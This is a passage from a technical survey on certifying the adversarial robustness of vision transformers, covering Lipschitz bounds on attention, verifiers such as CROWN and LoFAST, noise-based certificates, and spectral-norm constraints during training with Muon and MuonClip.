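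They fine-tuned ViT-B, a standard vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They compared JaSMin with ordinary training and with Specformer, a 2024 method that penalizes the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under attacks that may shift each colour value by up to 2/255 or 4/255 of its range. PGD here takes four steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks.

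| Data | Training | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.6 | 45.5 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Specformer | 97.7 | 49.9 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | JaSMin, k = 10 | 98.2 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Specformer | 90.1 | 28.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, first form | 88.8 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
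| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1 | 30.3 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 98.0 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Imagenette | Specformer | 98.1 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Imagenette | JaSMin, k = 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |

JaSMin improved accuracy under PGD by about 2 to 7 percentage points but usually slightly reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it also clearly lowered the local Lipschitz constant of the network after the patch-embedding layer, measured at each test image. Specformer hardly changed the average of this constant. These results support the idea that the spread of attention affects a model's sensitivity.

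The models are still far from robust. AutoAttack leaves at most 4.4% of answers correct on the two CIFAR datasets in the table. JaSMin's advantage over Specformer is not consistent. On CIFAR-10, its first form also reaches 4.4%, but its clean accuracy is 96.7%, a point below Specformer's.

These accuracies also do not certify robustness, because a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under another. They do set an upper limit on certified accuracy, since each successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image. For the CIFAR-100 model trained with the first form of JaSMin, even a perfect verifier could certify no more than 3.6% of the tested images as correct at 2/255.

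## Certified vision transformers that keep attention, 2023–2026

Researchers have tried two ways to certify a whole vision transformer without removing attention. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) converts pretrained transformers to L2 attention and shrinks their weights to lower the global bound. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) keeps dot-product attention and bounds how far the output can move from its value at a given image.

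### Shrinking a pretrained transformer

CertViT starts from pretrained weights because training a large vision transformer from scratch under a Lipschitz constraint takes too much computation. Gupta and Verma first replace each dot-product attention layer in their ImageNet models with tied L2 attention and train the new layers for 40 to 70 passes through the data, while keeping the rest of the encoder frozen. This lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

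They then record each layer's inputs and outputs on training images. For every weight matrix, they look for the replacement with the smallest sum of absolute entries that still reproduces the recorded outputs within a tolerance η. That sum is never below the spectral norm, so reducing it tends to reduce the spectral norm too. The search keeps a working copy Z of the weights and repeats three steps:

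- W = shrink(Z), which moves every entry towards zero by β and sets entries smaller than β to zero.
- U = project(2W − Z), the nearest matrix that reproduces the outputs within the tolerance.
- Z ← Z + λ·(U − W), where λ sets the step size.

This is the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard method for minimizing a quantity under a constraint. The printed version has W − U in the last step, which would move Z away from the solution. The search treats each layer separately, so it can run on all of them in parallel. Fine-tuning the whole network afterwards recovers some of the lost accuracy. Because the search is layer by layer and fine-tuning changes the weights again, a certificate requires a bound computed from the final weights.

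Gupta and Verma applied the method to 14 ImageNet models. The table shows six of them, with accuracies in percent and a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) in the Euclidean norm. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with a recipe that needs less data.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Original clean | Final clean | Under PGD | Lipschitz bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 5.2 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 32.4 | 10.9 | 21.7 |
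| DeiT-T | 5.2 | 72.6 | 67.2 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 20.2 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 72.9 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 1,720 | 0 |
| Swin-L | 179.4 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 30.2 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 278.4 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 0 |

Only the two smallest models have nonzero certified accuracy. Shrinking greatly reduced every model's bound, which started above 10²⁷, but the larger models' bounds are still too high. To certify an image at this radius, ViT-T/16 needs a margin of about 2.2, while ViT-B/16 needs about 343. The attack fails to change 59.3% of ViT-B/16's answers, so its certified accuracy of zero is probably due more to a loose bound than to a lack of robustness.

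### Which inputs CertViT's bound covers

Gupta and Verma bound attention using the result of Kim and colleagues, which holds for all inputs if each head uses the same weights for queries and keys and multiplies its values by the extra matrix A_h. The parameter counts fall by about one D × D matrix per layer, as expected when queries and keys share weights.

The bound for the rest of the network is less certain. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound the patch embedding and the feed-forward blocks, but they give no bound for layer normalization. Emadi's bound for a single normalization layer is about 316 at common settings, which is too large a factor to fit within a total bound of 10.9. If the patch embedding and the final classifier each have bound 1, keeping the total to 10.9 across the 24 residual connections of ViT-T/16 requires an average bound of only about 0.10 per block. Unless the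 calculation covers normalization in a way that the paper doesn't describe, the certificates for these transformers are not proven.

A smaller error is reading GELU's Lipschitz constant off a graph as 1.12 when it is about 1.129. Correcting this could raise the bound of a 12-layer network by at most 10%.

### Movement from a single image

A certificate only needs to compare a classifier's scores at an altered image with its scores at the original. A local Lipschitz bound also covers pairs of altered images, because it limits the ratio of output change to input change for every pair of points in the ball around the original. Havens and colleagues bound only the distance from the original output. This is a weaker guarantee, so the bound can be much smaller.

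The three-token example with t = 100 shows the difference. The first token starts at 1 and can move by at most 1, while the others stay fixed. Its output starts at about 100 and never falls below 0, so the output moves by at most 100. But the slope reaches 6,667 when the token is at 0, so any local Lipschitz bound for this region must be at least 6,667. Since the token can move by 1, the resulting bound on the output's movement is also at least 6,667.

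To bound the movement for a whole attention layer, let X be the original tokens and X′ the altered ones, with a Euclidean distance of at most r between them. Write P_h(X) for the attention weights of head h and V_h for the product of its value and output matrices. With a residual connection, the layer computes

F(X) = X + Σ P_h(X)·X·V_h

where the sum runs over the heads. Subtracting F(X) from F(X′), and adding and removing Σ P_h(X)·X′·V_h, splits the movement into two parts:

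F(X′) − F(X) = [ (X′ − X) + Σ P_h(X)·(X′ − X)·V_h ] + Σ ( P_h(X′) − P_h(X) )·X′·V_h

The value term, in brackets, holds the attention weights at their original values, so it is linear in X′ − X and its largest possible size is exactly ζ(X)·r. ζ(X) is the largest singular value of the bracketed linear map, which combines the residual connection and all the heads. Repeated multiplication can estimate ζ(X) without writing out the full matrix. Adding the separate norms of the residual connection and the heads would be simpler, but it would give a looser bound because it treats them as if they all stretched the same direction.

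The remaining sum is the weight term, in which the attention weights change. With A_h = W_K W_Qᵀ/√d, the scores of a head are X·A_hᵀ·Xᵀ. Replacing X by X′ changes them by two terms that are linear in X′ − X and one that is quadratic, with a total size of at most r·(‖XA_h‖ + ‖XA_hᵀ‖) + r²·‖A_h‖. The softmax never enlarges a change, so the attention weights move by no more than this. Multiplying by the largest possible size of X′·V_h gives Theorem 1, which Havens and colleagues call LoFAST:

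‖F(X′) − F(X)‖ ≤ ζ(X)·r + Σ r·( ‖XA_h‖ + ‖XA_hᵀ‖ + r‖A_h‖ )·( ‖XV_h‖ + r‖V_h‖ )

The norms on the right are spectral norms. A sharper version of the theorem replaces ‖XA_h‖ + ‖XA_hᵀ‖ with the norm of a single larger matrix. Havens and colleagues use a softmax constant of 1, so replacing it with Nair's value of ½ would halve the weight term.

In a network of several layers, the proven bound on how far one layer's output can move becomes the input radius r for the next layer. The prediction is certified if √2 times the bound for the final scores is less than the margin between the top two scores.

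The weight term grows roughly with the square of the token size, so the theorem is useful only for small tokens. In the three-token example with the first token at 1 and r = 1, the theorem gives a bound of about 40,000, far more than the actual movement.

For small inputs, though, the theorem is very accurate. Havens and colleagues used gradient ascent to look for the perturbation that moves the output of one residual attention layer furthest. For perturbations of size r = 0.1, the largest movement they found was 0.286, and LoFAST gives an upper bound of 0.294. The local Lipschitz bound from Specformer gives 197 for the same layer.

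### The transformer around LoFAST

Havens and colleagues change most of the network around attention to keep tokens and weights small. They replace layer normalization with a projection that shortens any token vector longer than √D to that length and leaves shorter ones unchanged. This projection is 1-Lipschitz because projecting two points onto a ball never increases the distance between them. Before each attention head, another projection limits every token to length 1. The patch embedding and feed-forward blocks are 1-Lipschitz by construction, and W_V and W_O have spectral norms of at most 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the experiment.

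These limits also restrict what attention can do. In a model with 384 numbers per token and eight heads, the scores are divided by √48, or about 6.9. If W_Q and W_K have spectral norm at most 1 and tokens have length at most 1, every score lies between −0.144 and 0.144, so no token can get more than about 1.33 times the attention of another. The network still uses the dot-product attention formula, but its heads can compute little more than a plain average. The patches are 16 pixels wide, so a CIFAR-10 image at its original size of 32 by 32 pixels has only four.

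Havens and colleagues trained such models with three or six layers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They plot certified accuracy for radii up to 0.1, smaller than the 0.141 used for CertViT. Limiting the norms of W_V and W_O to well below 1 was crucial for useful certificates. Holding them to 0.25 lowers the sensitivity but reduces clean accuracy. Extra layers improve clean accuracy, but the bound compounds with each one.

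### Comparison with general verifiers

CROWN is a bound-propagation verifier that replaces each nonlinear function with linear upper and lower bounds and combines them through the network. Shi and colleagues adapted it to dot-product attention in 2020. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced a verifier that uses zonotopes, regions with slanted sides that can represent how several numbers vary together. According to Havens and colleagues, both approaches require too much computation for large transformers on data such as CIFAR-10.

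The table compares LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using smaller models with 128 numbers per token. It gives certified robust accuracy in percent and the average time per image.

| Layers | Method | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | failed | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
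| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9 | failed | failed | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | failed | failed | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |

At the smallest radius, CROWN certifies 12 to 17 percentage points more of the images than LoFAST. LoFAST is 120 to 220 times faster and works at radii where CROWN fails because of numerical overflow. CROWN also runs out of memory with six or more layers. LoFAST's certified accuracy falls as layers are added, even at these small radii, so the tight result for one attention layer doesn't extend to a deep network.

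LoFAST and CROWN certify partly different images. Running LoFAST first and CROWN only on the images LoFAST could not certify gave 20.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.05 with a three-layer model, compared with 14.4% for CROWN alone. On SVHN, the combination raised certified accuracy from 27.5% to 29.5% and more than halved the time.

### How hard attention is to verify

When a verifier fails to certify an image, the cause may be a sensitive network or a loose bound. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, addresses this by proving how loose a bound on a single attention head can be. The head's output in a chosen direction is

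( Σ e^(s_j)·h_j ) / ( Σ e^(s_j) )

where s_j is the score of token j and h_j is its value in that direction. This exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ e^(s_j)·(h_j − λ) is positive. If the query token is fixed, each term depends on only one of the other tokens. A program can maximize the terms one at a time and then search for the largest λ that the output can reach, which gives the exact worst case in polynomial time.

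If the query can also change, it affects every score at once. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is then NP-hard, even with two tokens, when each entry of a token varies within its own interval. Once a score can vary by somewhere between 1.12 and 2, every polynomial-time verifier must sometimes give a bound that is loose by more than 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The result doesn't cover perturbations limited by Euclidean length, the kind that CertViT and LoFAST certify, and Ataei leaves most of that case open.

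Ataei's method bounds the change in an attention head's output by solving one optimization problem whose variables include the products of attention weights and token changes. The bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, while the output change shrinks only in proportion to it, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small perturbations.

Tests on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small confirmed this. The median error was 0.9% of the output's range of movement when every token could change by 0.1% of its length, and 13.5% when every token could change by 1%. The bound was tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

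CROWN loses precision because it bounds each operation separately and then adds the worst cases. In layer normalization, for example, the variance of a token with D entries contains the squared length of the centred perturbation divided by D, which is at most r²/D for a perturbation of length r. A verifier that bounds each entry separately allows every entry of the centred perturbation to have magnitude close to r at the same time, so its bound is (D − 1)·r²/D. For the 768 entries in GPT-2 small, this bound is 767 times too large.

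The method is still far from certifying a classifier. It handles one attention head at a time, for perturbations of tokens after normalization. Computing one bound took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, while a vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches has nearly 200 tokens per ImageNet image.

### Testing the verifiers themselves

Benchmarks for verifiers usually lack known answers, so an incorrect certificate can go unnoticed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 test cases that are mathematically proven to be robust. Seventeen use softmax attention in which the highest-scoring token can't change. Another 18 have one dominant token and use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler weighting.

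Of the five verifiers tested, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solved all 35 attention cases. PyRAT solved the 17 softmax cases in about 6 seconds each, compared with about 140 seconds for the other two, but doesn't support linear attention. Marabou and nnenum support neither kind. The perfect scores are weak evidence of how the verifiers would perform on trained transformers, because each case contains a single attention module and has a margin large enough for a simple norm bound to prove robustness, so loose bounds were enough.

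The known answers also exposed errors in the verifiers. Several reported counterexamples that did not exist, for instance at 99.9% of the largest radius at which a ReLU network is robust. In a separate test on non-robust networks, a bug made one popular verifier certify some of them as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

Ataei had a similar problem with numerical precision. In 230 of 60,154 preliminary runs, the solver returned an upper bound below a value the head could reach. The final method therefore adds a correction that keeps the bound valid even when the solver's answer is inexact.

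### Adding noise before attention

Another way to certify a transformer is to add random noise before the first attention layer, so attention needs no bound. PixelDP, a defence from 2019, adapts this idea from differential privacy, a method for hiding individual records in a data set. It adds noise after an early layer whose sensitivity has a known bound and averages the network's outputs over many noisy runs. The noise makes the results for two similar images statistically hard to tell apart, and no later layer can undo that, however sensitive it is.

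Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, added noise just after the patch embedding, which is linear and easy to bound. At the lowest noise level, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84.8% with Gaussian noise and 28.9% with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, compared with 92.9% without noise.

The cause was the bound that PixelDP uses for Laplace noise. It adds up the absolute values of all the weights attached to one colour channel, here 192 outputs times 16 pixel positions, or 3,072 weights. But the patches don't overlap, so each pixel uses only one of the 16 positions. The bound is valid but far too high, and scaling the weights to bring it down to 1 left the signal only about 4% as strong as the noise. Using the exact norm instead raised accuracy to 70.8%, and limiting the spectral norm raised it to 85.5%. Contractive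 L2 attention had a similar problem.

PixelDP's original proof for Laplace noise doesn't apply under the spectral limit, so Yan and colleagues derived a certificate that does. With this certificate, a model certified 51.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.05. Ordinary randomized smoothing certified 75.8% with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images, so these results give no reason to prefer Laplace noise.

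These certificates do not measure how stable attention is. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues put the noise in a small separate network in front of either a convolutional classifier or a vision transformer. At one moderate level of Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the convolutional classifier and 4.2 for the transformer. When they added noise after the first attention block of a model for SVHN, accuracy stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they added. The model had learned to compensate for the noise during training, and there was no certificate because the layers before the noise had no bound.

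### Certified accuracy of networks with attention

The next table lists the main results, with accuracies in percent and Euclidean radii for pixel values between 0 and 1. An asterisk marks CertViT results, which depend on the missing bound for layer normalization. A dagger marks guarantees that hold only with high probability and for an average over noisy runs. Results with either mark are not directly comparable with the unmarked rows.

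| Network | Data | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, 1.1 million parameters* | MNIST digits | 1.58 | 97.8 | 54.5 |
| CertViT, 4.1 million* | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 75.1 | 33.1 |
| CertViT, 4.9 million* | CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 46.2 | 9.1 |
| CertViT, 9.1 million* | TinyImageNet | 0.141 | 36.3 | 2.3 |
| CertViT, ViT-T/16* | ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| LoFAST, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | not given | 16.0 |
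| LoFAST, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | not given | 3.0 |
| LoFAST then α,β-CROWN, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | not given | 20.0 |
| LoFAST then α,β-CROWN, 3 layers | SVHN | 0.05 | not given | 29.5 |
| Repaired Laplace noise† | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 81.1 | 51.7 |
| Gaussian noise and adversarial training† | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Gaussian noise and adversarial training† | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 43.4 |
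| Randomized smoothing† | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

Gupta and Verma also applied their method to convolutional networks, which gives the most direct comparison with networks that have no attention. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 2.5 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 81.2% and a certified accuracy of 69.1%, compared with the transformer's certified accuracy of 33.1% at the same radius. On TinyImageNet, the certified accuracies were 26.3% for the convolutional network and 2.3% for the transformer. The transformer was also less accurate under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, at 42.7% against 69.8%. A tighter bound for the same transformer could not have closed the gap, because no certificate can cover an image on which an attack succeeds.

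## Keeping weight matrices bounded throughout training, 2024–2025

A Lipschitz bound computed from a network's starting weights stops being valid once training enlarges those weights. If ten matrices in a chain start with spectral norm 1 and each grows to 3, the bound rises from 1 to 59,049. LipsFormer has this problem because it normalized its matrices only before training. Keeping a bound throughout training requires layers whose Lipschitz constants are bounded when their weights are small, and a training method that keeps the weights small. Large, Liu and colleagues designed such layers in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, and Newhouse and colleagues added the weight constraints a year later.

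### Residual connections and attention with bound 1

Large and colleagues wanted a single learning rate to work for networks of any width and depth. They tried to give every block a Lipschitz bound of 1, which required two changes to the transformer.

The first change is the averaged residual connection described earlier, which keeps the bound at 1 if every block has bound 1. A transformer with L layers has 2L residual connections, so each block's output gets a weight of 1/(2L). If each block has a larger bound K, the whole stack's bound is at most e^(K−1), whatever its depth. With K = 4 and 12 layers, for example, the bound is 16.9, and adding layers never raises it above 20.1. Large and colleagues also prove that averaging limits the network's second derivatives independently of depth, which helps explain why the same learning rate can suit shallow and deep networks.

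The second change divides attention scores by d instead of √d. Vaswani and colleagues chose √d because the inner product of two random vectors with d entries of variance 1 is typically about √d in size. But training can align queries with keys, and two identical vectors of root-mean-square size 1 have an inner product of d. Dividing by d keeps every score between −1 and 1 for vectors of this size.

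With this scaling, attention has bound 1 in the max-token RMS norm if no query, key or value has a size above 1. The proof adds two effects:

- If the values move while the weights stay fixed, each output moves by at most the largest value movement, because it is an average of the values.
- If the queries move by Δq and the keys by Δk, the absolute changes in one token's attention weights add up to at most ‖Δq‖·‖k‖ + ‖q‖·‖Δk‖. With sizes of at most 1, this is no more than ‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖, and values of size at most 1 turn it into an output movement no larger than that.

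The output therefore moves by at most ‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖. Using √d instead of d could make the second effect √d times as large, or eight times for d = 64. If the tokens move by r and the three weight matrices have norm 1, then queries, keys and values each move by up to r, and the output moves by at most 3r. Large and colleagues multiply the output by ⅓ to reduce this bound to r. Before this scaling, the first output in the three-token example with t = 1 and all weights equal to 1 can move 1.67 times as far as the tokens, which is within the limit of 3.

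The bound depends strongly on the size condition. Newhouse and colleagues extend it to larger vectors, for which it becomes

max( 1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖) )

If queries, keys and values all have size 4, the bound is 16. Blocks with larger weights can also lengthen the token vectors that reach later layers, so the attention bound can grow with depth even though the residual connections average their inputs.

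The size condition also has to hold for each head separately, and limiting the norm of the full query matrix does not ensure this. With H heads, one head's query can have size √H if the other heads' queries are zero, and the same is true of keys and values. With eight heads, applying the three-token construction to such a head gives a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.1, even after multiplication by ⅓. A valid multi-head bound has to limit each head's matrices or allow for the larger sizes.

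Like LipschitzNorm, keeping scores between −1 and 1 also makes attention nearly uniform on long sequences, unless the queries and keys exceed size 1.

Large and colleagues did not certify their transformer. They kept layer normalization, which has a Lipschitz bound near 1 only for tokens of roughly unit size, and used √2·GELU, which they treated as 1-Lipschitz although its constant is about 1.6. They started with orthogonal weights but did not limit them during training, and suggested doing so in future work. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization, divided GELU by 1.1289 to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, and constrained the weights after every training step.

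### Seven ways to limit a weight matrix

Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much W stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and U and V contain the directions. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven constraints that change the singular values but not the directions.

The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 2.2, 2.1 and 0.5. The target spectral norm is 2, and the two forms of weight decay remove 10%.

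| Method | Effect on singular values | Result | Is the norm guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all by the same fraction | 1.98, 1.89, 0.45 | Only if the optimizer's steps have limited norm |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks only the largest | 1.98, 2.10, 0.50 | No |
| Spectral normalization | Rescales all so that the largest meets the target | 2.00, 1.91, 0.45 | Yes, if the norm estimate is accurate |
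| Projection towards orthogonal matrices | Sets all to the target | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | Yes, up to approximation error |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to the target | 2.00, 2.10, 0.50 | No |
| Spectral soft cap | Smoothly lowers the large ones | 2.00, 1.94, 0.50 | Yes, if steps have limited norm |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers those above the target to the target | 2.00, 2.00, 0.50 | Yes, up to approximation error |

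Spectral weight decay and the spectral hammer fail in this example because the second singular value is also above 2. Spectral normalization lowers both of the top singular values, but it also shrinks the smallest one, which was already within the bound. Projection instead enlarges the smallest singular value fourfold, so training can no longer produce a square matrix that discards part of its input.

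Spectral normalization needs an estimate of the largest singular value, and the usual iterative estimate approaches the true value from below, so the rescaled matrix's norm can exceed its target. In their largest models, Newhouse and colleagues used only two iterations, and the norms exceeded the target by about 10%. In a chain of 20 matrices, a 10% excess in each would multiply the Lipschitz bound by 6.7, so a certificate should use accurately measured norms instead of the target.

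For the hard cap, they use the identity

min(σ, β) = ½ · ( β + σ − |β − σ| )

where β is the ceiling. They can apply it to a whole matrix with the matrix sign function, which replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. The Newton–Schulz iteration approximates this function using only matrix multiplications, which are fast on GPUs. In its simplest form, it replaces W with 1.5·W − 0.5·WWᵀW. The product WWᵀW has the same directions as W but cubed singular values, so each singular value x becomes 1.5x − 0.5x³. A value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

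A full singular value decomposition would make the cap exact, but it is slow on GPUs. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) still uses one for language models, clipping the singular values after an ordinary AdamW step.

### Muon and the weight-decay ceiling

Whether weight decay can guarantee a bound on a weight matrix's norm depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a suitable optimizer in *Muon*. Like most optimizers, Muon keeps a running average of past gradients, called the momentum. If the momentum of a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon's step is η·UVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. As *MuCon* (2026) explains, this replaces every nonzero singular value of the momentum with 1. The spectral norm of the step is therefore exactly η, however large the gradients are.

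Weight decay λ multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step. Since the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, the new weights W′ satisfy

‖W′‖ ≤ (1 − λη)·‖W‖ + η

If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ. A norm that starts at or below 1/λ therefore never exceeds it during training. The learning rate η cancels, so the bound also holds when η changes over time.

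The best CIFAR-10 run with Muon and weight decay used λ = 0.1, which gives a ceiling of 10. If η = 0.02, decay removes 0.02 at norm 10, and the step can add at most 0.02. At norm 4, decay removes only 0.008, so the norm can still grow. It approaches 10 only if successive steps push in the same direction.

In practice the ceiling is a little higher, because Newton–Schulz does not set the singular values exactly to 1. The version Newhouse and colleagues used in their largest models can produce values up to 1.145, and they allowed another 5% for rounding. The step is then at most about 1.2·η, which gives a ceiling of 12.

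Some implementations also rescale the step. PyTorch offers a setting from Moonshot AI that multiplies the step for an A × B matrix by 0.2·√max(A, B). This lets users reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW, but it raises the ceiling by the same factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and λ = 0.1, the ceiling becomes 128.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, limits the individual entries of each update rather than its spectral norm. It divides each entry of the momentum by a running estimate of that entry's gradient size, so most entries of the update are at most the learning rate η in size. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries of size η has a spectral norm of about 64·η if the signs are random, but 1,024·η if the signs are all the same. With weight decay λ = 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the weight matrix's spectral norm would therefore be about 10,000, too high for a useful certificate.

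*Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks the spectral norm of one attention layer's output matrix over 8,000 training steps. The norm grew explosively under AdamW and moderately under Muon. The model had only 94 million parameters, and its weight matrices were products of two thinner matrices, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

However, Muon alone doesn't stop spectral norms from growing. *Muown* (2026) reports that they drifted upwards in a 500-million-parameter transformer trained with Muon, in step with the length of each matrix's longest row. Fixing the row lengths at their starting values removed the systematic growth.

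### The spectral soft cap

Newhouse and colleagues designed the soft cap to exploit Muon's limited step. It applies two polynomials to every singular value x, one after the other:

p₁(x) = x − α·x³, then p₂(x) = x + α·x³

As in Newton–Schulz, matrix multiplications are enough to apply them, with no need to compute the singular values. The combined effect is

x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹

The terms in x³ cancel, so small singular values barely change, while the x⁵ term pulls large ones down.

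Theorem 3.1 gives the value of α that keeps the norm below a ceiling σ_max. In the worst case, a singular value starts at the ceiling, weight decay shrinks it, and Muon's step adds the full η. It then equals

k = σ_max·(1 − λη) + η

The method chooses the smallest positive α for which the two polynomials map k to σ_max. With σ_max = 2, η = 0.2 and no weight decay, k is 2.2 and α is about 0.040, the value used in the table's example. The argument also requires the combined curve to increase up to k, which it does unless the step η is a large fraction of σ_max.

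Newhouse and colleagues recompute α whenever the learning rate changes. At η = 0.02, for example, α falls to about 0.014. If it stayed at 0.040, the cap would remove more at each step than Muon could add, and the weights would shrink well below the ceiling. The weights can still shrink somewhat late in training, because the calculation assumes that every step pushes directly against the ceiling.

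They also describe a gentler method that applies weight decay only to the part of each singular value above a threshold β. If decay removes a fraction λ of that excess after every step, the norm settles no higher than β + η·(1 − λ)/λ, where η is the learning rate. With β = 2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, this bound is 2.18, and it approaches 2 as the learning rate falls to zero.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare

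Newhouse and colleagues first tested the constraints on small fully connected networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Each network had three weight matrices and 256 hidden units per layer. The team trained networks with 1,610 combinations of optimizer, constraint, strength and learning rate, 682 with AdamW and 928 with Muon. They used the soft and hard caps only with Muon.

For both weight decay and spectral normalization, switching from AdamW to Muon gave the same performance at a lower Lipschitz bound. Among the Muon runs, spectral normalization and the two caps gave the best combinations of low loss and low bound. Their most accurate networks came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with weight decay, with lower bounds. The other methods came within four points. Every constraint with a preset target met it except the spectral hammer, which is unsurprising because a single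 Muon step can raise many singular values at once.

The most accurate capped and normalized networks had ceilings of 5 or 6. Three matrices with a ceiling of 6 allow a Lipschitz bound of up to 216, so even on this small task the networks needed a bound well above 1 to fit the data.

In the second sweep, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with about two million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, varying the norm ceiling from 1 to 3. Each model had three layers with four heads and token vectors of 256 numbers. Muon again gave better combinations of loss and Lipschitz bound than AdamW, and the soft cap improved them further. The lowest validation loss was 1.20, from a model with a bound of 6.02 in the max-token RMS norm. A model with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29.

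Each sweep compares the best of many runs, and every CIFAR-10 run used the same random seed. The results are good evidence that Muon helps, since the gain appears with several constraints and on two tasks, but weaker evidence for ranking the three leading constraints. On a much larger task with internet text, matching an ordinary model required astronomically large bounds.

Newhouse and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Lipschitz bound makes a network more robust. They compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, each with an accuracy of about 45%. One, trained with Muon and a soft cap of 3, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. When they attacked both on 2,000 test images, the first network's accuracy fell more slowly as the perturbations grew.

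Newhouse and colleagues state both bounds in root-mean-square norms. With 3,072 input values and ten output scores, these correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. An image with a margin of 1 would have a certified radius of 0.82 in the first network and 0.0016 in the second. But the first network may also have smaller margins, and the test measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. The networks also differ in optimizer and constraint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The test didn't include a transformer, so it gives no direct evidence that these constraints make attention more robust.

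### MuonClip in Kimi K2

Developers of large language models also limit weights during training, but mainly to prevent instability. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI that activates 32 billion parameters per token. They had found that with plain Muon, attention scores could grow until training became unstable. According to the notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), capping the scores was not enough because the inner products grow too large before the cap applies.

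Bai and colleagues therefore combined Muon with QK-clip and named the result MuonClip. After a training step, QK-clip shrinks the query and key weights if the largest attention score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, for example, halving both matrices divides every score by four. With MuonClip, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

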